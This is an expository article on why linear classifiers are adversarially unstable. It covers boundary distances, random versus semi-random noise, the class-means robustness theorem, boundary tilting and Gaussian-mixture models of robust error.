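# Adversarial instability of linear classifiers under random and semi-random noise

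## Linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations and three kinds of noise

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "aeroplane" to a photograph. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses the label by the sign of the total. A classifier is adversarially unstable if a very small change to the input, chosen to change the label, tends to succeed. The same classifier may still give the original label under random noise many times larger. For linear classifiers this difference has an exact mathematical explanation. Parts of that explanation also apply to deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of computation and are not linear as a whole.

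Interest in the subject dates from 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate image-recognition networks tolerated visible random noise but changed their answers after alterations a person could hardly see. Researchers first attributed this to the networks' extreme nonlinearity, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed it to their linearity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard then sought proofs in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), starting with classifiers simple enough to analyse completely. Linear classifiers are a reasonable place to start because they have the same weakness. For example, softmax regression, a linear method for several classes, also fails on adversarial inputs.

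### The distance to the decision boundary

An input x is a list of d numbers, and d is its dimension. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has d = 10,000. The classifier consists of a weight vector w, also a list of d numbers, and a constant b. Its score for the input is

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x is the sum of the products w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary. This is a hyperplane: a line when d = 2, an ordinary plane when d = 3, and a flat surface of dimension d − 1 in general. The weight vector stands at right angles to it.

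The theorems also use risk and the ℓ2 norm. The risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from the data. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation r, written ‖r‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

How small a perturbation can change the label? Adding r to the input changes the score from f(x) to f(x) + w·r. To bring the score to zero, r must satisfy w·r = −f(x). (Most of this literature counts an input that lands exactly on the boundary as having changed its label.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that |w·r| can never exceed ‖w‖‖r‖, so any perturbation that reaches the boundary has a length of at least

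|f(x)| / ‖w‖.

A perturbation attains this minimum only if it points straight along w, towards the boundary. The one that does so is

r* = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²,

which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe as the orthogonal projection of the input onto the hyperplane. A case in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, the norm of w is 5, and the distance is therefore 4. The formula gives r* = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and moves the input to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

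A high score does not by itself mean a large distance from the boundary, because multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every score by ten without moving the boundary.

With several classes, each class k has its own weight vector and score, and the classifier assigns the label with the highest score. The region that receives a given label is a polyhedron with one face for each class whose region borders it. The distance to the face for class k is the difference between the assigned class's score and class k's score, divided by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The perturbation r* leads to the nearest face. This may not be the face of the class with the second-highest score, because a class with a lower score may have a weight vector that differs more from the assigned class's.

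The adversarial robustness, ρ_adv, is the mean distance over the data distribution. The margin used in support vector machines, a standard method for training linear classifiers, is instead the smallest distance among the training points. Fawzi and colleagues average the distance itself, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first divide each distance by the norm of the input, so figures from the two papers are comparable only when the inputs have norm 1. Low risk and high robustness are separate properties. For example, a rule that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but misclassifies every input whose true label is different.

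### Three kinds of noise as one problem

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses one definition for both adversarial and random noise: the shortest perturbation within a subspace S of the input space that changes the label. If S is the whole input space, of dimension d, this is the adversarial perturbation r*. If S is a line in a random direction, its length is the amount of random noise the classifier can tolerate along that line. Semi-random noise is the intermediate case, where S is a random subspace of dimension m. The subspace is chosen at random, and an adversary then picks the worst perturbation inside it.

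For a linear classifier, the derivation above applies to all of these cases with one change. When a perturbation is confined to S, only the projection of w onto S, written w_S, affects the classifier's output. The shortest label-changing perturbation therefore has length |f(x)| / ‖w_S‖, and the difference between adversarial and random noise depends only on how much of w lies in a random subspace.

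Consider an input with d = 10,000 at distance 1 from the hyperplane. We can choose perpendicular axes so that one is perpendicular to the hyperplane and the other 9,999 are parallel to it. A random direction has components of roughly similar size along all of them, so a step of length 1 moves the input only about 1/√d = 0.01 towards the hyperplane or away from it. The step must therefore be about 100 times longer to cross. The projection of the normal vector w onto a random subspace of dimension m = 100 has about √(m/d) = 0.1 of the length of w, so a perturbation within that subspace needs a length of about 10.

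| Kind of noise | Dimension of the allowed subspace | Length needed to change the label | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Semi-random | 100 | about 10 | 0.1 |
| Random | 1 | of order 100 | 1 |

The last column divides the length by √d to give the typical change per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a typical change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, and few viewers would notice it. A typical change of 1 would destroy the picture. Fawzi and colleagues emphasized the case in the middle row in their 2016 paper. In a randomly chosen subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions, the required perturbation is only ten times the minimum length, which may still be imperceptible in a complex image.

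"Of order 100" is a deliberately loose estimate. The required length exceeds about 150 along half of all random lines and roughly 800 along one in ten, because some lines run almost parallel to the hyperplane. The required length varies much less for semi-random noise, and with m = 100 it nearly always falls between 8.5 and 12.

We can also measure how often noise of a fixed length changes the label. In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues used this approach to find the largest radius at which no more than a small share of random perturbations change the label. For the example above and a share of 1 per cent, the radius is about 43. At length 100, the share is about 16 per cent. The share can never exceed one half, however strong the noise, because half of all directions lead away from the hyperplane.

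They also measured both quantities on linear support vector machines, with images scaled to norm 1. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08 for handwritten 4s against 5s and 0.04 for photographs of airplanes against automobiles. The 1 per cent radius was 0.97 for the digits and 0.94 for the photographs. The ratios of radius to distance are about 12 and 24, which match the flat-geometry prediction of 0.43√d, where d is 784 for the digits and 3,072 for the colour photographs.

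Random noise of a more modest length hardly ever succeeds. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that noise from a ball of a given radius crosses a flat boundary with a probability of at most

½ (1 − (distance/radius)²)^(d/2).

For the example input, random noise of radius 10 changes the label with probability below one in 10²². An adversary who chooses a perturbation of the same radius within a random 100-dimensional subspace succeeds about half the time.

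Deep networks show the same broad pattern, with an important discrepancy. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and attacked each image using the gradient of the network's training loss. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on every image whose label the attack had changed. When the perturbations were up to five times as long as the attack, about 2.6 per cent of the images changed label at least once. At up to ten times, about 41 per cent did, whereas the bound for a flat boundary at the attack's distance would allow about one image in 5,000. Either the attacks missed the nearest point of the boundary or the boundary bends, but the experiment does not show which.

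### Is the distance small, and how does random noise compare with it?

The puzzle of 2014 contains two questions that the literature often merges. The first is why the distance to the boundary is so small in absolute terms that an imperceptible change is enough to cross it. The second is why random noise must be so much larger than this distance to have the same effect. For a linear classifier, the factor of √d explains only the second.

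The ratio can be the same for a fragile classifier and a robust one. Suppose that the example input lies at distance 20 from the decision boundary instead of 1. Random noise must now be of order 2,000 to change the label, so the ratio is still 100. However, a uniformly mid-grey image of this size has norm 50, so the smallest label-changing perturbation has risen from 2 per cent of the image's norm to 40 per cent, which is large enough to notice.

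Measurements on trained networks support this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the average distance for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, at 20 per cent of the image's norm. For VGG-19, a much deeper network for photographs, Fawzi and colleagues reported 0.3 per cent in 2015. Both figures come from a search that may not find the smallest perturbation, so the true distances may be shorter. The relative distances differ by a factor of more than 60. Yet when Fawzi and colleagues tested networks of both types in 2016, using random subspaces with one hundredth of the dimensions, the semi-random noise needed was on average within 5 per cent of √(d/m) times the distance in each case. They called this result "a quantitative and generic explanation" of what earlier experiments had found. It explains the gap between kinds of noise, but not the size of the distance itself.

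High dimension alone does not make the distance small either. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) challenges the common belief that it does, arguing that this belief assumes data of comparable density in high and low dimensions. One of its theorems shows that if every classifier on the original handwritten digit images is open to perturbations of a certain size, then every classifier on copies enlarged b times is open to perturbations b times that size, with at least the same probability. For example, a linear classifier can be adapted to enlarged images by replacing each pixel with a ten-by-ten block of identical pixels and dividing its weight equally among the copies. The scores stay the same, while the dimension d grows a hundredfold. The distance to the boundary and the norm of the image both grow tenfold, as √d does, so in relative terms the classifier is exactly as fragile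 as before.

A large ratio also does not guarantee that random noise is harmless. If the example input lies at distance 0.01 from the boundary, random noise of length 1 changes its label in about 16 per cent of draws, although the ratio is still 100. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case of this kind, in which typical distances shrink towards zero as the dimension grows and the probability that random noise of a fixed size causes an error stays above a positive constant. Tolerance of random noise therefore depends on the distance as well as the dimension, since √d times the distance must not be small.

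The two questions also need different kinds of proof. The comparison with random noise assumes only a flat boundary and noise that is equally likely in every direction, and it holds for each input separately, whatever the classifier's accuracy. A limit on the distance requires some knowledge of the data, because the two classes can lie far from a hyperplane on either side. Fawzi and colleagues therefore proved two separate theorems for linear classifiers in 2015. Their limit on ρ_adv depends on the risk and the distance between the means of the two classes, neither of which appears in their comparison with random noise.

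## How the distance between class means limits robustness

The limit on robustness that Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015 relies on the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average input. If the average handwritten 4 and the average handwritten 5 are almost the same image, every linear classifier gives them scores that differ little relative to the norm of its weights. The classifier can still place nearly all the 4s on one side of its hyperplane and nearly all the 5s on the other, but only if most of them lie close to the hyperplane.

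### From a score to a distance

The theorem concerns two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It assumes that each input has one true label and that no input has a norm above some number M. For images scaled to norm 1, M = 1.

For most classifiers there is no simple formula for the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues therefore assume that the score limits this distance. Their assumption (A) requires two constants, τ > 0 and γ between 0 and 1, such that every input x within the bound satisfies

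distance from x to the boundary ≤ τ |f(x)|^γ.

Under this assumption, an input with a score near zero must lie near the boundary. For a linear classifier the distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖, so the assumption holds as an equality with τ = 1/‖w‖ and γ = 1. Since Stanisław Łojasiewicz's work in 1961, mathematicians have proved inequalities of this form for broad families of functions, including piecewise linear functions and therefore many neural networks. Explicit values of τ are much harder to obtain, and without them the argument yields no number for a particular network.

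Lemma 4.1 turns assumption (A) into a limit on the average distance:

ρ_adv ≤ 4^(1−γ) τ (p₊E₊[f] − p₋E₋[f] + 2‖f‖∞R)^γ.

Here p₊ and p₋ are the proportions of the two classes, E₊[f] and E₋[f] are their average scores, R is the risk, and ‖f‖∞ is the largest absolute score of any input within the bound.

The linear case has a short proof. If an input is correctly labelled, |f(x)| = y·f(x). If it is mislabelled, y·f(x) is negative, so |f(x)| = y·f(x) + 2|f(x)|. The average of |f(x)| over all the data is therefore the average of y·f(x) plus twice the mislabelled inputs' contribution to the average of |f(x)|. The first term is p₊E₊[f] − p₋E₋[f], and the second is at most 2‖f‖∞R. Dividing by ‖w‖ converts the scores into distances and gives the lemma.

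### The theorem for linear classifiers

The lemma still depends on the classifier's average scores. Theorem 5.2 replaces them with a property of the data. Let m₊ and m₋ be the means of the two classes, and let the classes be equally large. The constant b then cancels, and the average of y·f(x) is ½w·(m₊ − m₋). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

w·(m₊ − m₋) ≤ ‖w‖‖m₊ − m₋‖,

and the norm of w disappears when we divide by it. If b = 0, the same inequality shows that no score exceeds M‖w‖. The result is

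ρ_adv ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖ + 2M·R.

If b is not zero but |b| ≤ M‖w‖, a score can be as large as 2M‖w‖, and the last term becomes 4M·R. The condition on b excludes only classifiers that give every input the same label. For classes of unequal size, the limit is ‖p₊m₊ − p₋m₋‖ + M(|p₊ − p₋| + 4R).

The distance ‖m₊ − m₋‖ between the class means measures how distinguishable the two classes are to a linear classifier, and no training algorithm can change it. If the means are close together, a linear classifier can be accurate or robust, but not both.

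The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact only when w points along the line between the class means. Let δ be the angle between w and that line. For equally large classes and a classifier without errors, the derivation above gives an equality:

ρ_adv = ½‖m₊ − m₋‖ cos δ.

The distance between the means therefore sets the maximum, and a classifier loses part of it if its weight vector points in another direction.

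### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with square images of d pixels. Each image contains one bright line, which is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical images are also slightly brighter. Their background pixels have the value a and their line pixels have the value 1 + a, while the corresponding values in the horizontal images are −a and 1 − a.

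A person would tell the classes apart by the orientation of the line, but a linear classifier cannot. Averaged over all positions of the line, the two classes differ only in brightness, by 2a in every pixel. The distance between the means is therefore 2a√d, so a linear classifier that makes no errors can have a robustness of at most a√d. If a were zero, the means would coincide and no linear classifier could separate the classes.

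The best linear rule adds up the pixels, divides by √d and subtracts 1. A line contains √d pixels, so the pixels of a vertical image sum to √d + da. Its score is therefore a√d, and a horizontal image scores −a√d. Because the weight vector has norm 1, the absolute value of each score is the image's distance from the boundary, and the rule reaches the theorem's limit with zero risk. With d = 25 and a = 0.02, the robustness is 0.1. Darkening every pixel of a vertical image by 0.02 brings it to the boundary, although the nearest horizontal image is about 2.8 away.

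Fawzi and colleagues also computed the greatest robustness any linear classifier can have at each level of risk in this 25-pixel problem. The theorem's limit matched this maximum at zero risk and was somewhat higher at other levels of risk.

A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can respond to orientation. In an image of two by two pixels, let x₁ and x₂ be the left column from top to bottom, and x₃ and x₄ the right column. The rule is

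f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

The quadratic rule multiplies the differences along the two diagonals, which gives 1 for both vertical lines and −1 for both horizontal lines. The value of a has no effect because it cancels in each difference. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary makes the two pixels on one diagonal equal by moving each of them ½ toward the other, so its length is 1/√2, or about 0.71. When a = 0.05, images from opposite classes are about 1.43 apart, so the boundary lies almost exactly halfway between them, and no rule that classifies every image correctly could be noticeably more robust. The best linear rule for the same images has a robustness of only 2a, which is 0.1 in this case.

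### The limit for quadratic classifiers

Theorem 6.2 applies the same lemma to scores of the form f(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues. Such a score can grow with the square of the distance from the boundary, so assumption (A) holds with γ = ½ and the limit contains a square root:

ρ_adv ≤ 2√(K‖p₊C₊ − p₋C₋‖_* + 2M²K·R).

C₊ and C₋ are the second-moment matrices of the classes, whose entries are the class averages of the products xᵢxⱼ. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. K is a cap on how unequal the largest positive and largest negative eigenvalues may be in size. (The preprint has M where the proof needs M², which makes no difference for images of norm 1.)

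Distinguishability for quadratic classifiers is therefore the distance between the classes' second moments, which can be large even when their means coincide. For the two-by-two images, the nuclear norm of C₊ − C₋ is 2 + 8a, while the distance between the means is 4a. As a shrinks to zero, the limit on robustness approaches zero for linear classifiers but stays above 2 for quadratic ones.

A high upper limit does not prove that a robust classifier exists. A limit of 2 is above the distance of 1.43 between the images, so it excludes nothing. Only the explicit rule shows that a robust quadratic classifier exists here. In the preprint, Fawzi and colleagues took the higher limit to suggest that adversarial examples are harder to find for more flexible classifiers, meaning those from families that can form more complicated boundaries. In the 2018 journal version, they were more careful and wrote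 only that it suggests robust classifiers exist in flexible families.

### Experiments with support vector machines

The robustness figures for linear support vector machines in the previous section come from a larger comparison. Fawzi and colleagues trained five support vector machines to separate handwritten 4s from 5s, using 2,000 training images shifted by small random amounts. They trained another five to separate airplanes from automobiles, using 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Each test set contained 1,000 images, and every image had norm 1.

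Each group had one linear machine, two polynomial machines (one of degree 2 and one of degree 3), and two that used radial basis functions (RBFs), which score an input by its closeness to training examples. A smaller RBF width allows a more intricate boundary. The robustness figures for the nonlinear machines, like those for deep networks in the previous section, come from a search and may be too high.

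| Classifier | Digits: training / test error | Digits: ρ_adv | Photographs: training / test error | Photographs: ρ_adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.8% / 7.0% | 0.08 | 14.5% / 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 0% / 1% | 0.19 | 4.2% / 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0% / 0.6% | 0.24 | 4% / 15% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 1 | 0% / 1.1% | 0.16 | 7.6% / 16% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 0.1 | 0% / 0.5% | 0.32 | 0% / 13.1% | 0.06 |

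The average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. On the digits, the flexible machines were two to four times as robust as the linear one, and the robustness of the most flexible was almost half the average distance. On the photographs, flexibility reduced the error rate but hardly changed the robustness. The quadratic machine made fewer errors than the linear one but was slightly less robust.

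### Does the theorem account for these results?

Fawzi and colleagues attribute the linear classifier's low robustness on the digits to the small distance between the class means. Half that distance was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, not far above the measured robustness of 0.08 and 0.04. But the theorem also contains a risk term, which is much larger here than half the distance.

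The robustness figures are averages over the training images, so the relevant risk is the training error. With M = 1, equally large classes and a nonzero b, the full limit is 0.14 + 4 × 0.048, or about 0.33, for the digits and 0.06 + 4 × 0.145, or about 0.64, for the photographs. The average distance from a photograph to the nearest one of the other class is 0.39. A classifier without errors must place its boundary between the two, so its average robustness cannot exceed 0.39, which is below the 0.64 limit. Setting b to zero lowers the limits to about 0.24 and 0.35, still several times the measured values.

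The theorem also could not certify even an error-free linear classifier as fragile by the paper's own standard, because half the distance between the class means is above the threshold for a small perturbation on both datasets. Fawzi and colleagues set this threshold at a tenth of the average distance to the nearest image of the other class. This gives 0.072 for the digits and 0.039 for the photographs.

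The risk term is large because the proof uses the largest distance from the boundary that the data allow for every mislabelled input, although such inputs are often close to the boundary. If their average distance is no greater than the average for all inputs, the derivation gives a limit of ½‖m₊ − m₋‖/(1 − 2R), which is about 0.15 for the digits and 0.08 for the photographs. Both are roughly a fifth of the distance between neighbouring images of opposite classes. The experiments did not check this assumption, but if it holds, the class means do explain much of the linear machines' fragility.

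The theorem for quadratic classifiers gives limits too loose to explain the measured robustness. Even without the risk term, they are 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, about twice the distances between neighbouring images. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the limit for the photographs is far above the measured 0.03, and suggest that better training might close some of the gap.

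### Too little flexibility or too much linearity?

Fawzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial instability results from the "low flexibility" of classifiers compared with the difficulty of the task. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed it to excessive linearity. The two explanations differ on when a linear classifier is fragile, but they overlap because Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbations.

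Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a linear classifier can have adversarial examples if its input has a high enough dimension. If an adversary changes every pixel by a small amount ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum grows with the number of pixels, so the score can change a lot even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

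Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the original score can grow just as fast. Their experiment agrees with the scaling argument in the previous section. They trained linear support vector machines on handwritten 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. The error rate was 2.7 per cent at both sizes. The length of the perturbation needed to misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, nearly in proportion to the width of the image.

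They also constructed a 10,000-dimensional task on which a linear classifier is robust. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and separated the classes perfectly. To reach the decision boundary, an adversary must turn the whole right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes.

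This example contradicts the claim that linearity and high dimension are sufficient, but it agrees with the theorem on class means. The right half contains 5,000 pixels, so the means are √5,000 ≈ 71 apart, and the classifier reaches the maximum robustness of about 35. The distance between class means distinguishes this task from the line images, but the linear explanation does not.

### Boundary tilting

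Tanay and Griffin proposed that a classifier becomes fragile when its boundary tilts towards the data. They compare it with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean, so its weight vector points along the line between the means. If the classifier's boundary passes close to the midpoint between the means, they measure the strength of its adversarial examples by δ, the angle between its weight vector and this line.

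Tilting the decision boundary can leave accuracy almost unchanged. For example, if a corner pixel has nearly the same value in every image, a classifier can give it a very large weight and adjust the bias b to compensate, and nearly all its predictions stay the same. But an adversary can change the pixel, and because the weight is so large, a tiny change is enough to change the prediction.

Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of tilting the boundary for normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in another. A tilt from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2 per cent of the labels, but it reduces the average distance to the boundary to about a sixth.

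Their experiments on 3s and 7s show that ordinary training can cause such tilting. They varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Under a very strong penalty, every training image counts equally in the solution, so the weight vector points almost exactly along the line between the means. The angle was about 4 degrees at the strongest setting and 83 degrees at the weakest. Test error was lowest in between, so some tilting improved accuracy, and tilting beyond that was overfitting. Training error was close to zero at the weakest setting, so by the equality above, the average distance on the training images was only about an eighth of the maximum.

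Tanay and Griffin replaced 5 per cent of the half-noise images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. A regularised classifier tilted by only 3 degrees. An unregularised one fitted every noise image and tilted by 87 degrees, after which its labels could be changed by barely visible perturbations, similar to those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep image-recognition network. Inflexibility cannot explain this failure, because a robust linear classifier was available for the task.

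The results of Fawzi and colleagues show a similar loss. Their linear classifier for 4s and 5s had a robustness of 0.08, while half the distance between the class means was 0.14. If the two classes were about equally large, the angle between its weight vector and the line through the means must have been more than 50 degrees.

Regularisation does not always prevent tilting. Tanay and Griffin also trained a machine on whitened images. Whitening, a common form of preprocessing, rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, which greatly magnifies directions in which the original images hardly vary. The machine had a test error of 1.5 per cent, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its labels. This is consistent with the theorem on class means, which gives a maximum for robustness but no minimum.

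Tilting does not fully explain fragility either. The best linear rule for the line images has an angle of zero, since it weights every pixel equally and the class means differ equally in every pixel, but it is still fragile because the means are so close together. Tanay and Griffin accept that this can happen. They attribute the adversarial examples of well-regularised linear classifiers to the models' lack of expressiveness, which is close to the flexibility explanation, and attribute only the additional fragility caused by tilting to overfitting.

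### The same explanations for deep networks

None of these arguments proves why deep networks are fragile. The best evidence for the linear explanation is that an attack designed for linear models also works on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the slope of a network's training loss at each image and changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increased the loss. The network then misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered handwritten digits.

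Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so an exact linear explanation of adversarial examples requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and reported that they lie on different pieces, and that a path in the attack direction crosses more pieces than one in a random direction. This rules out an exact linear explanation, but a linear approximation may still work if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, which would be consistent with the success of the attack.

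The evidence for flexibility is mixed. Fawzi and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and stopped training so that all three had an error rate of about 35 per cent. The second layer increased robustness considerably and the third only slightly. Adding more feature maps to a layer had almost no effect. Extra layers and extra feature maps both make a network more flexible, so flexibility in general does not predict robustness.

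For some tasks, no amount of flexibility may be enough to make a classifier robust. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) assumes that a smooth function generates the images from a long list of random numbers. Under this assumption, small perturbations can change the label that any classifier gives to most images, provided it divides the images fairly evenly between classes.

Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of tilting caused by overfitting, but did not test this. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea by conjecturing that adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarially perturbed images, removes tilting along directions in which the data vary little.

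Recent measurements are consistent with the conjecture. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther from the images and made them flatter. A network can therefore become more robust without a more flexible architecture or a more curved boundary, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of either the flexibility or the linearity explanation. However, these measurements do not confirm tilting, because distance and curvature do not show how a boundary is oriented relative to the data.

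## Linear classifiers learned from noisy high-dimensional data

The theorem on class means gives an upper bound on the robustness of a linear classifier, but not the error rate for perturbations of a given length. It also takes the weight vector as given, but in practice an algorithm has to estimate it from a limited number of examples. We can calculate the error rate and the effect of this estimation exactly when the data form two overlapping Gaussian clouds, and much of the later theory uses this model.

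### The two-Gaussian model

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input

x = yμ + σz.

Here μ is a fixed vector, z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The class means are μ and −μ, so by symmetry we can set b = 0.

The product y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. It has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, so

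standard error = Φ(−w·μ / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. A perturbation of length ε can lower y(w·x) by at most ε‖w‖. If an adversary may perturb every input by that much,

robust error = Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖) / (σ‖w‖)).

As before, let δ be the angle between w and the line through the class means. Then w·μ/‖w‖ equals ‖μ‖ cos δ, the distance from each class mean to the hyperplane. Both errors are smallest when δ is zero, so w = μ gives the most accurate and most robust linear classifier.

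When ‖μ‖ = 3, σ = 1 and d = 10,000, the best classifier misclassifies a fraction Φ(−3), or 0.13 per cent, of inputs. Adversarial perturbations of length 1 raise its error to 2.3 per cent, length 2 to 16 per cent and length 3 to 50 per cent. A typical input has norm 100, so an adversarial perturbation 3 per cent as long makes the classifier no better than guessing. Random noise of length 3 would raise the error by less than 0.001 percentage points.

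### Is the best classifier at fault?

The robust error counts a perturbed input as mislabelled whenever the prediction differs from the original y. It does so even if the perturbation has moved the input to a place where the other class is far more common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x belongs to the positive class is

1 / (1 + exp(−2μ·x/σ²)),

which exceeds one half exactly when μ·x is positive. No classifier of any kind can therefore be more accurate than the linear rule w = μ. Now move an input from the positive class mean a distance of 4 towards the other class. The classifier changes its answer, and among inputs that naturally occur at the new position, the new answer is right 99.75 per cent of the time.

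No other classifier would be more robust. If an adversary subtracts yμ from every input, only σz remains, which has the same distribution for both classes, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50 per cent at ε = ‖μ‖. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) shows, for a more general version of the model, that the most robust classifier of any kind is linear for smaller perturbations too.

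The perturbation looks small because nearly all of the input is noise. Two inputs from opposite classes are typically about 141 apart, but the class means are only 6 apart. Fawzi and colleagues set the threshold for fragility at a tenth of the distance to the nearest input of the other class. Even the best possible classifier would count as fragile by that threshold.

Accuracy and robustness conflict when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate weight vector is Σ⁻¹μ. Kumano gives the most robust one as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ increases with the perturbation length ε. For example, let μ = (2, 0.5), with a noise variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The most accurate classifier relies almost entirely on the second direction and misclassifies about four inputs in 100 million, but perturbations of length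 1 make it misclassify almost all of them. The most robust classifier at this length misclassifies 1.1 per cent of inputs without perturbations and 13 per cent with them.

The accurate classifier in this example has a tilted boundary in Tanay and Griffin's sense. The boundary tilts because the low-variance direction identifies the class, not because of overfitting, so it would tilt even with unlimited data.

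### Consistent perturbations

A perturbation reveals a flaw in the classifier only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study such perturbations. In their basic setting, the true label depends on a linear score w⋆·x, either through its sign or through a probability that rises with it. A consistent perturbation changes the classifier's prediction but leaves w⋆·x unchanged. This is stricter than preserving the label, because a perturbation could change the score without changing its sign. Their measures therefore understate the vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations, while the ordinary robust error overstates it.

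The two-Gaussian model fits this definition with w⋆ = μ, since the probability of each class depends only on μ·x.

A perturbation that leaves w⋆·x unchanged must be perpendicular to w⋆, so the formula for perturbations confined to a subspace applies. The shortest consistent perturbation has length |w·x|/‖w_⊥‖, where w_⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to w⋆. If δ is now the angle between w and w⋆, this length equals

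(distance to the boundary) / sin δ.

At an angle of 30 degrees, the shortest consistent perturbation is twice as long as the shortest perturbation of any kind. At 80 degrees, it is less than 2 per cent longer. At zero degrees, there are no consistent perturbations of any length. This is the case for the best classifier in the two-Gaussian model, so all its additional errors under attack come from perturbations that also change the probability of each class.

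Vilucchio and colleagues define two error measures on this basis. The consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels after the worst consistent perturbation, including those it already mislabelled. The consistent boundary error counts only the inputs that it labels correctly before that perturbation and incorrectly after it.

They also calculate how many inputs have a consistent perturbation within a given length. If each entry of x is normal with variance 1/d, a typical input has norm 1 and the share is

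2Φ(ε√d sin δ) − 1.

With d = 10,000 and an angle of 60 degrees, perturbations of length 0.01 change the prediction for 61 per cent of inputs without changing the true score. For a fixed length and angle, this share approaches 100 per cent as d grows. High dimension is again only part of the cause, because this data model also places inputs close to the true boundary. When d = 10,000, half of them lie within 0.0067 of it, and that distance shrinks as 1/√d too.

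### Estimating the weight vector from a sample

A learner does not know μ. The simplest estimate is the average of the training inputs, with the sign of the negative ones reversed:

ŵ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ = μ + (σ/√n)g,

where g is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The estimation error is small in every single direction, but there are d of them. Its squared length is about σ²d/n, nearly all of it perpendicular to μ, and therefore

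cos δ ≈ ‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n).

The table applies the formulas above to the same example, with ‖μ‖ = 3, σ = 1 and d = 10,000. Both robust errors are for perturbations of length 1.

| Training examples | Angle δ | Distance from class mean to boundary | Standard error | Robust error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73° | 0.86 | 19% | 55% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 47° | 2.06 | 1.9% | 14% | 9.0% |
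| 10,000 | 18° | 2.85 | 0.22% | 3.2% | 0.57% |
| 100,000 | 6° | 2.98 | 0.14% | 2.4% | 0.20% |
| Unlimited | 0° | 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.13% |

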